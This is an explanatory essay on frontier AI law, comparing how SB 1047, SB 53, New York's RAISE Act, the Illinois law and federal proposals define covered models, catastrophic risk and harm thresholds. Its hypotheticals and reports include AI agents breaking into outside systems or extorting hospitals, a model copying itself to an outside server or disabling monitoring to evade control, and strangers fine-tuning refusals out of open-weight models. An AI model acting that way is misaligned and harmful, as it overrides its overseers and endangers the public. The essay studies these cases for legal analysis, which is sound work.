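# Catastrophic Harm and Tamper Resistance in Frontier AI Law

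## What frontier AI laws cover and why they need these definitions

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. They are meant to prevent disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union regulates the same kind of model through one part of its much broader AI Act.

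A legislature writing a frontier AI law has to decide which models and companies the law covers and which harms it should prevent. It also has to account for changes that people other than the developer can make to a model after its release. Both tasks require definitions, which depend on a few technical ideas.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A modern AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called model weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model produces good outputs. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and change the model.

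Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts so that new drafts follow the house style. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training. It can add abilities or undo what the developer trained in.

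That includes safeguards, the measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can train a safeguard into the weights, for example by teaching the model to refuse questions about growing a pathogen. A company that hosts the model can also add safeguards around it, such as software that screens requests and answers, or identity checks on customers. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards trained into them.

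### Counting operations

There is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, so legislatures have used a stand-in. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, the most common one is the number of computing operations used to train the model. An operation is one basic calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Murphy Institute's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gives the number in words as 100 septillion. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. As a rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, or fragment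 of text, in the training data, so engineers can estimate the total in advance.

New York and Illinois use the same figure, as does the July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and works differently. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

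Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for any of these thresholds. The Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. Rules written for a handful of systems will therefore cover many more, including many that are well behind the leading models by then.

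The compute count can also miss capable models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computing. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026.

A company can work out the compute count before training starts, and an outsider can roughly check it. Neither is true of "dangerous capability". SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to weigh both properties when it reviews the definitions each year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would then have to pass, so updates are slow. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that an agency can update a definition far more easily than a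 legislature can, but a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court.

### One developer under SB 53

An invented company, Northlake, trains a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the run takes 6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 9 × 10^25, which is just under the 10^26 threshold. Northlake then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers. SB 53 adds the two together, because its count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so Northlake now has a frontier model and is a frontier developer. If it had planned from the outset to use that much computing, it would have been a frontier developer from the day training began.

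Northlake's revenue last year was $300 million. SB 53 places its heavier duties on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, so Northlake has few duties for now. It must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model that includes the intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents, which the statute lists, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law does not require it to assess that risk, and the civil penalties do not apply to a company of its size.

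Next year Northlake has $600 million in revenue, and from the following January it is a large frontier developer. It must then write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

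The definition of catastrophic risk affects what Northlake has to assess. Roughly, the term covers a foreseeable risk that one incident, arising through a listed pathway, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Northlake's assessment should therefore test whether the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but not whether it gives ruinous tax advice, even if many customers follow that advice.

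Then an intruder copies the weights from Northlake's servers. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If nobody has been hurt, Northlake doesn't have to report the theft under that provision, even though the thief now has everything needed to run the model. If someone had been hurt and Northlake didn't report it, the Attorney General could sue the company for up to $1 million. The same penalty applies if Northlake violates its own framework.

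### Changes after release

Suppose instead that Northlake gives the weights away. SB 53 treats this as deployment, since "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or copying. Northlake tests the model, finds that it reliably refuses to help with weapons, publishes its report and releases the weights. A month later, a stranger fine-tunes a copy on examples of answers to dangerous questions. This removes the refusals but not the model's underlying knowledge. If someone then uses the copy to help carry out a mass poisoning, they will have used a version that Northlake never tested.

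The law's duties fit this case badly. The framework's item on securing weights covers only unreleased weights, and Northlake's are public. The stranger is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much computing power a person has used, and the fine-tuning took very little. That leaves Northlake, which met its main duties on release day by reporting honestly on a model that refused harmful requests at the time.

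The same text can also be read more strictly. Catastrophic risk means a *foreseeable* risk that the developer's deployment of the model will materially contribute to the harm. If everyone in the field knows that strangers strip refusals from open-weight models, then the stripping is foreseeable, and Northlake should have assessed the model as an attacker would leave it. SB 53 does not state this explicitly. The strength of this reading depends partly on the model's tamper resistance, which is how much skill, data and computing it takes to defeat the safeguards. A test of the untouched model reveals little about the risk of releasing it if removing the refusals takes an afternoon, but a good deal more if it takes a large laboratory several months. A legal definition of the harm therefore needs some account of tampering, and a duty to prevent tampering cannot require more than developers know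 how to do.

### The laws and their status in December 2026

- EU AI Act. The European Union adopted it in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.
- SB 1047 (California). Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. In a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Bustamante gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and it never became law.
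- SB 53 (California). Newsom signed this successor, also by Wiener, on September 29, 2025. It has been in force since January 2026.
- RAISE Act (New York). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the December text and put a new one, much closer to SB 53, in its place. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.
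- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit start only in January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.
- AB 1 (California). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced this bill to strengthen SB 53 on December 7, 2026. It is not law, and the Legislature can take it up from January.

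SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted that aim and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But Newsom argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

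The complaint about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold and narrows the target further by reserving most of its duties for companies with high revenue. Those duties are lighter than the earlier bill's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the requirements that were dropped, including the ability to shut a model down completely, safety protocols before training begins, annual outside audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 was also designed to produce the kind of evidence that had been called for. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to generate information about AI risks that later policy can draw on.

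New York and Illinois have since adopted parts of the vetoed bill. Both set a 72-hour deadline, and Illinois also requires the audits. In California, AB 1 would let the state suspend a model in an emergency. It would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The same article quotes Newsom calling the 2024 veto "the right decision at the time". AB 1 follows a year in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says it is unclear whether any of that year's incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about the incidents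 comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

Congress could still override much of this. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years after enactment any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced it as of December 2026.

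## How statutes define critical harm and catastrophic risk

American frontier AI laws use two terms for the disasters they aim to prevent. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act defined a "critical harm", while SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law define a "catastrophic risk". Each definition sets a minimum amount of harm and lists pathways, which are the kinds of model conduct that the harm must arise from.

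The earliest bill, SB 1047, defined "critical harm" through three specific pathways and a catch-all for other harms of comparable severity, as recorded in the online archive AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). New York's first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the term, dropped the catch-all and added a numerical casualty threshold. SB 53 then replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and rewrote the pathways, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's definition almost word for word.

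| Law | Term | Amount | Pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Critical harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; serious crime by a model under limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act, original text (2025) | Critical harm | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | Same four kinds of weapon; serious crime by a model with no meaningful human intervention |
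| SB 53 (2025), amended RAISE Act (2026), Illinois law (2026) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model; evading control |

### A harm or a risk of harm

A critical harm is something that happens, such as a nerve agent attack that kills hundreds. A catastrophic risk can exist without anything happening.

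The definitions of critical harm and catastrophic risk differ because the laws impose different duties. SB 1047 prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and the original RAISE Act had a similar ban. In both bills, the definition covered only the harm, and the ban addressed its likelihood. SB 53 has no such ban and instead requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk and publish summaries of what they find, so its definition of catastrophic risk includes likelihood.

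Suppose the invented company Northlake, now a large developer, estimates a 1 in 500 chance that its new model will help someone carry out an attack that kills hundreds. Under SB 1047, Northlake would have had to decide whether that risk was unreasonable, presumably by weighing it against the model's benefits and the cost of further precautions, and withhold the model if it was. Under SB 53, Northlake can release the model, but it must describe the risk honestly and do whatever its own framework prescribes for a risk of that size.

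The difference also matters after a disaster. If a model helped with a mass poisoning, SB 1047 would have treated the poisoning as a critical harm even if nobody had thought of the method before. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that an unforeseeable risk was never a "catastrophic risk", so the deaths were not harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which is one of the events developers must report. The wording allows this argument, but a court might well reject it because it would excuse developers from reporting the cases from which the state could learn most.

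A risk definition also makes it harder to prove that a company lied. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that says its model poses no such risk is giving an estimate, so a later disaster would not be enough to show that the company had broken the law.

Illinois legislators considered bills on both critical harm and catastrophic risk. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defined "critical harm" much as New York first did, with 100 or more casualties "caused or materially enabled" by a frontier model. The bill that became law defines catastrophic risk instead. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found a similar pattern across states, where the most demanding bills failed and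 more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, became law.

### "Foreseeable and material"

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material." In negligence law, courts decide whether a harm was foreseeable by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected. If that standard applies to SB 53, a developer cannot make a risk unforeseeable by declining to test for it, especially once other companies have published results showing the same danger in similar models.

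The meaning of "material" is less clear. It presumably excludes remote possibilities, but it does not set a probability. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly used "foreseeable and non-trivial", which seems to be a lower standard. If "material" refers to probability alone, a 1 in 1,000 chance might not qualify. American securities law instead weighs both the probability and the size of an uncertain event. By that method, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 20,000 deaths comes to 20 expected deaths, which most people would call material. This approach seems to suit SB 53 better, because a definition written for rare and enormous disasters would hardly ever apply if "material" meant "likely".

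SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not set those thresholds. In practice, the developer is therefore the first to decide whether the risk exists. Two companies could run the same tests on similar models, get the same results and reach different conclusions.

The risk must also come from the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. The original RAISE Act listed only use, storage and release. Adding development extends the definition to harm a model causes while the company is still training it. The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a separate causation requirement.

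### The amount of harm, in a single incident

SB 53 sets the minimum at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. Exactly 50 casualties are not enough. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the figure as "50+" for a federal bill whose text also uses "more than 50". The two forms differ by only one person, but drafters use both, as in the original RAISE Act's "one hundred or more", so a reader has to check which one applies.

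Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same threshold, so an attack that kills five people and leaves 60 in intensive care qualifies, although the synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) mentions only deaths. Financial damage has a separate threshold, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither.

SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties". Its weapons pathway required them, with no alternative threshold for financial damage. If terrorists had used a model's help to contaminate a city centre with radioactive material, but everyone had got out in time, only the catch-all provision could have covered the attack, even if the clean-up had cost several billion dollars.

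SB 53 adds that the harm must arise from a "single incident", another phrase it does not define. How long the harm lasts seems not to matter. If someone releases an engineered virus once and people die of it over the following year, all the deaths arise from that release. Repeated or scattered acts are harder to classify. Over three months, AI agents might extort $5 million each from 400 hospitals, for a total of $2 billion. That looks like one incident if a single agent ran the whole campaign to a single plan, but like 400 incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold, if 400 unconnected criminals each ran their own copy of the model.

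The earlier texts were broader on this point. SB 1047 expressly covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", and the original RAISE Act had no single-incident condition. SB 53's single-incident condition leaves out harm that results when many users each do a moderate amount of damage, which widely used software can readily cause.

### An amount and a pathway

SB 53's definition has this structure:

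(more than 50 casualties OR more than $1 billion in property damage) AND a single incident AND (weapons help OR unsupervised crime or cyberattack OR evading control)

The law treats a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent as a catastrophic risk only if the harm could foreseeably reach one of the two amounts. Some published summaries list the amounts and the pathways as alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is. On that reading, a developer would have to treat any such attack as a catastrophic risk, even one that cost a single company $2 million.

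The opposite mistake is to leave out the pathways, as the Assembly committee's synopsis does when it describes catastrophic risks only by their death toll (more than 50) or their cost ($1 billion). The same document later gives the full definition. If the definition had no pathways, Northlake would have to assess its model's tax advice.

The sentence is imperfectly drafted because the pathways follow the words "arising from a single incident", which come directly after the property damage. Courts sometimes attach a trailing phrase only to the nearest item in a list, so a lawyer could argue that the pathways limit only the property damage and that any 50 deaths count. The argument is weak, because weapons would then matter only for the property damage they caused. The federal FRONTIER Act copies the sentence but puts a comma before "arising", which makes it easier to read the phrase as applying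 to deaths as well.

### The pathways

According to the Assembly committee, late amendments to SB 53 merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is probably why the pathways in SB 53's definition describe what a model does (providing, engaging, evading), whereas SB 1047 mostly described the resulting harm.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered the creation or use of a weapon that a model had caused or materially enabled, without setting a standard for the quality of the model's help. SB 53 requires "expert-level assistance" but does not specify the field of expertise. Making a biological weapon takes several skills. A model might match a specialist at working out why a cell culture keeps dying, yet offer no more than a textbook on spreading the finished agent. If the cell culture were a novice's only obstacle, expert help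 with that step could be enough. A developer should therefore compare its model with specialists on each step and also test whether it will write out a complete recipe.

The crime pathway is narrower in SB 53 than in either earlier text. SB 1047's version covered a model under "limited" human oversight, whereas SB 53's covers only a model with no "meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision. A user who tells an agent to raise money by any means and then goes on holiday is clearly not supervising it. Someone who approves 300 requests a day without reading them probably isn't either, but a developer could dispute that.

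The list of crimes also became shorter. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act included any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 53 lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft. An AI agent running a chemical plant might ignore a series of alarms and vent toxic gas, killing 60 people. A human operator who did this through gross negligence would probably be charged with manslaughter, which SB 1047 covered and SB 53 does not.

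Murder and theft also depend on the offender's intent, and a court cannot easily establish what a model intends. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because its test is which crime a human would have committed by the same conduct, but a court must still decide what that hypothetical human intended. Courts usually infer intent from conduct, and the same method could work here. For example, if an agent writes false invoices, sends them out and moves the payments to a new account, a court could infer that a human who did the same intended to steal.

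Cyberattacks belong to the same pathway, so they too count only if they are unsupervised, which leaves a large gap. A criminal could use a model to find a weakness in a water utility's control system and write the code to exploit it, checking each step personally. Even if hundreds of people died, the attack would not fit the crime pathway, and SB 53's weapons pathway does not mention cyber weapons. SB 1047 covered this case because it applied to a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a catastrophic concern, so the gap may be an accident of drafting. SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect, because the target no longer has to be critical infrastructure. An unsupervised attack on a payroll company could therefore count if the losses were high enough.

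SB 53 introduces evading control as a pathway to catastrophic risk. The original RAISE Act required developers to describe how they would test whether a model could evade control, but it did not treat evasion as a pathway to critical harm. Evasion is the broadest pathway in SB 53 because the resulting harm need not involve a weapon or a crime. The definition would apply, for example, if a model copied itself to an outside server against its developer's instructions, the copy's activity there disrupted an ambulance dispatch system, and more than 50 people died.

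The word "evading" implies that the model has done something. An open-weight model is out of its developer's control from the day of release, but it has not evaded anyone. The same is true of a stolen model that follows the thief's instructions. Harm from those models has to qualify under the weapons or crime pathway.

### The catch-all in SB 1047

SB 1047's list of critical harms ended with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the harms it named, without limiting how they might be caused.

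The main objection to a clause covering other harms of "comparable severity" is that it is vague. SB 1047's ban on release applied to an unreasonable risk of any critical harm, including harms covered only by this clause. A senior officer also had to sign a yearly statement assessing the critical harms the model might cause. A developer can test whether a model helps with nerve agents but cannot design a test for a harm nobody has named. It would therefore struggle to know in advance whether it had complied, and a law that carries penalties should give fair notice of what it forbids. The phrase "comparable severity" is only a partial guide, because one of the harms used for comparison, "mass casualties", is also undefined.

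Defenders of the clause can reply that it was narrower than it looks. Courts generally read a broad phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, so the harm would have had to resemble a weapons attack, an attack on infrastructure or a serious crime. The $500 million figure gave some idea of scale. Most of the developer's duties required only reasonable care, so a company would not have broken them by missing a harm that no careful company would have anticipated. Legislators in 2024 also could not have listed every way later models might cause a disaster.

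The reply answers the complaint about punishment better than the complaint about planning, because a company that need only take reasonable care still has to decide how wide a range of harms to look for. The narrow reading is also a problem for the clause's defenders, because if a court confined the clause to harms much like the listed ones, the clause would do little about the unfamiliar harms it was meant to cover.

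SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws have no catch-all for new kinds of danger. California's Legislature will have to pass an amendment to cover one. The Department of Technology's yearly review will not necessarily prompt that amendment, because it covers the definitions of the models and developers but not that of "catastrophic risk". In New York and Illinois, the agencies' yearly reports, which begin in January 2028 and January 2029 respectively, can recommend changes to any part of the law.

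### Cases the pathways may miss

The first example is a hypothetical power failure caused by an honest mistake. A utility lets a model manage electricity flow across a region. During a cold spell, the model misreads a faulty sensor and disconnects the wrong lines. The resulting four-day blackout kills 200 people and causes $6 billion in damage. Both figures are far above SB 53's minimums, and the blackout is plainly a single incident.

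None of SB 53's pathways fits this case, however. The utility gave the model access to the grid, so there was no cyberattack. A human who made the same mistake would not have committed murder, assault, extortion or theft, and the model did not evade anyone's control. SB 1047's specific pathways would not have covered the case either, unless the error was bad enough to count as gross negligence, but its catch-all very likely would have. The result under SB 53 would change if an engineer had ordered the model to stop and it had carried on, since it would then have evaded its user's control. SB 53's findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but its definition covers a malfunction only if it resembles a crime or the model evades human control.

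Mass manipulation also fits these definitions poorly. If an unsupervised agent cheats people out of $2 billion through one coordinated fraud, SB 53 covers it as theft by false pretense. If a model persuades millions of people to refuse a vaccine and thousands die, nobody has committed a listed crime. Incitement to violence is a less clear case. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act expressly included soliciting or aiding a crime, but SB 53 does not, so it would cover incitement only if the arguments prosecutors usually make for treating encouragement of a murder as murder also applied to a model. A manipulated election would normally involve no deaths or property damage, so it would fall outside every numerical threshold. It is debatable whether it would have been a grave harm to "public safety and security" under SB 1047's catch-all.

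A gradual loss of human control is the hardest case to fit within these definitions. Companies and governments might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide faster and usually better. After some years, people might be unable to take those decisions back, because too few staff would know how to make them or because competitors who kept using AI would overtake them. There would be no single incident, and the models would not have evaded control, since people gave it to them one step at a time. There might also be no identifiable deaths or losses. SB 53's evasion pathway suits a sudden break, such as a model disabling its monitoring software. Even then, the break must create a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

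There is a reasonable case for leaving these harms out. Developers can test whether a model helps with weapons or tries to escape, and publish results that outsiders can compare, but they have no comparable test for the slow erosion of human control. Other laws also still apply. Duties under the amended RAISE Act, for instance, are cumulative with those under other laws, so the utility's customers could still sue over the blackout. But frontier AI laws are supposed to supplement lawsuits by making companies look for disasters beforehand. SB 53 doesn't require large developers to look for a catastrophic grid error, even if they know that utilities are using their models.

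### The federal proposals

Two proposals before Congress, a bill and a company's draft, start from SB 53's definition. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text dated July 22, keeps SB 53's amounts, single-incident requirement and three pathways, but changes the weapons pathway.

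The bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. This closes much of the gap for hackers who use a model as a tool, because the weapons pathway has no condition about human oversight. The bill also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available", so the test becomes whether someone could get the help elsewhere, regardless of its quality. A short, simple answer could count if it contained an unpublished detail. Patient coaching based on published papers is harder to classify, because only the facts are public.

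The new phrase may also open a loophole. SB 53 excludes information that the public can already get from a source "other than a foundation model", and the FRONTIER Act keeps that exclusion. The bill's weapons pathway lacks the foundation-model qualification, so once one freely downloadable model gave a type of weapons help, every other developer could argue that the same help was publicly available.

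Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because the bill defines a risk instead of a harm, a catastrophic risk is "present" as soon as it is foreseeable and material, even if any attack is years away. Read literally, the definition makes every existing catastrophic risk an imminent one. Courts would probably try to give "imminent" some meaning of its own, but the bill would be clearer if it required that the *harm* be imminent.

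In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposes defining catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to "significant death, injury, or damage", with a footnote recommending a definition in line with SB 53. It prioritizes four categories of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three. The last category has no counterpart in SB 53. It describes an activity that could lead to disaster, so it might draw attention to some gradual changes that a list of final harms misses.

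In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the draft represents the June proposals. It also reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) words the threshold as "killing or injuring", without "seriously", which would be a much lower bar.

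The risk would have to stem from the creation or release of a biological weapon, from a cyberattack, or from the model evading its developer's controls. Unlike SB 53's list, this one omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and evasion of a user's control. It also drops automated research, which was on the June list. The reported wording is broader than SB 53 on cyberattacks because it does not limit them to those without human supervision.

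Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and contends that it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The reported definition partly supports this criticism because it requires the risk itself to be imminent. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model will probably help someone build a pathogen within three years. That is a foreseeable and material risk under SB 53, and on a literal reading of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act on it at once. The government would probably have to wait until the risk was imminent under Anthropic's draft.

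## Counting deaths and dollars, or judging severity without numbers

California's legislators have changed the harm threshold in their frontier AI bills several times since 2024 and have seldom explained why. The EU's AI Act sets no minimum death toll or financial loss for systemic risk, so developers and regulators must judge for themselves how severe a possible harm would be.

### Where the numbers came from

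| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 draft | "Mass casualties" (weapons only) | At least $500 million (cyberattacks and autonomous crime only) |
| SB 1047, final text, 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million (not for weapons) |
| RAISE Act, original text, 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
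| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| AB 1, December 2026 | One or more | No reported change |

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed the March draft of SB 1047 for a hearing that April. It called the required level of harm "substantial" and cited both that level and the computing threshold to show how extreme the bill's targets were. Its discussion of the definition does not explain why the dollar figure was $500 million.

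The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, supported the bill but objected to the $500 million figure. In a letter that the committee quotes, the institute called it "remarkably high" and extremely hard to assess in early testing. A company can test whether a model can break into a power company's control system, but whether the break-in would cost $400 million or $600 million depends on the weather, the backup generators and how fast engineers restore service.

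The institute wanted to drop the dollar figure for cyberattacks and crimes, and to count property damage caused by weapons. The final bill did neither, but it also let mass casualties count for cyberattacks and crimes. Under the March draft, an attack on hospital computers that killed 300 people but did little monetary damage could have counted only under the catch-all provision.

In 2025, the original RAISE Act and the July draft of SB 53 both doubled the dollar figure and set a number for casualties. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2025) credits the SB 53 draft's new provisions to the recommendations of an expert working group that Newsom had convened after the veto. The group advised deciding which harms to cover by looking at marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people already accept from tools such as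 search engines. This is a reason to single out expert help with weapons, but not a basis for choosing a particular number. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) repeated the figures in the synopsis of its July analysis without explaining them.

By September the casualty figure had fallen by half. That month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. The list omits the new figure, which makes sense because a lower threshold broadens the bill. The committee gave no reason for the drop. It also compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act on reporting deadlines and penalties without mentioning that New York's casualty figure was twice as high.

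The casualty and damage thresholds no longer match as well as they did, and nobody seems to have chosen either the old ratio or the new one on purpose. With thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, the law treats one casualty as equal to $10 million of damage, fairly close to the roughly $13 million that US agencies use for a life when they weigh the costs of safety rules. With a threshold of 50 people, one casualty equals $20 million, and a serious injury counts as much as a death.

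The September amendments also changed which losses count. The July draft covered damage to "rights in money or property", while the enacted law covers damage to, or loss of, property and excludes any fall in the value of shares. If an AI agent stole $200 million from a listed company and its market value fell by $3 billion in response, only the $200 million would count. It is less clear whether sales lost while a company's computers are down would count, because a lost sale is not obviously property. Lost sales often make up most of the damage from large cyberattacks, so a court's answer could decide whether an attack comes close to $1 billion.

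### The case for a number and the case against

A company that faces penalties needs to know in advance what the law covers, and a numerical threshold is clearer than a phrase like "grave harm". Numbers also keep a law narrow. In 2024 the trade group Chamber of Progress complained that SB 1047 made developers guard against "every conceivable harm". A threshold of $500 million partly addresses that complaint, since most harm from software costs far less. A number is also hard to reinterpret after the event, when an official might want to call 12 deaths catastrophic because they made headlines, or a company might want to call 80 deaths minor.

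Any cut-off will separate similar cases. In 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. By the usual count, they killed 13 people and severely injured about 50, and around a thousand others had temporary vision problems. If a model had given the cult expert help, the roughly 63 deaths and severe injuries would have passed SB 53's threshold. They would have fallen short of the 100 required by the July draft and the original RAISE Act, unless a court counted the temporary vision problems as serious injuries.

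The threshold is arbitrary in the same sense as every speed limit. A more serious problem is that it doesn't distinguish degrees of severity. An attack with 51 casualties and one with five million fall into the same category, while an attack that police stop the night before has no casualties, though it may reveal just as much about the model. Nuclear regulators handle this with the International Nuclear Event Scale, which has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The bottom three are for incidents short of an accident. SB 53 has no such scale, but it lets developers write "multiple-tiered thresholds" into their frameworks, so each company can choose whether to add degrees of severity.

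### A number inside a forecast

SB 53 attaches its number to a risk, so a developer has to judge the chance of passing 50 casualties before anything has happened.

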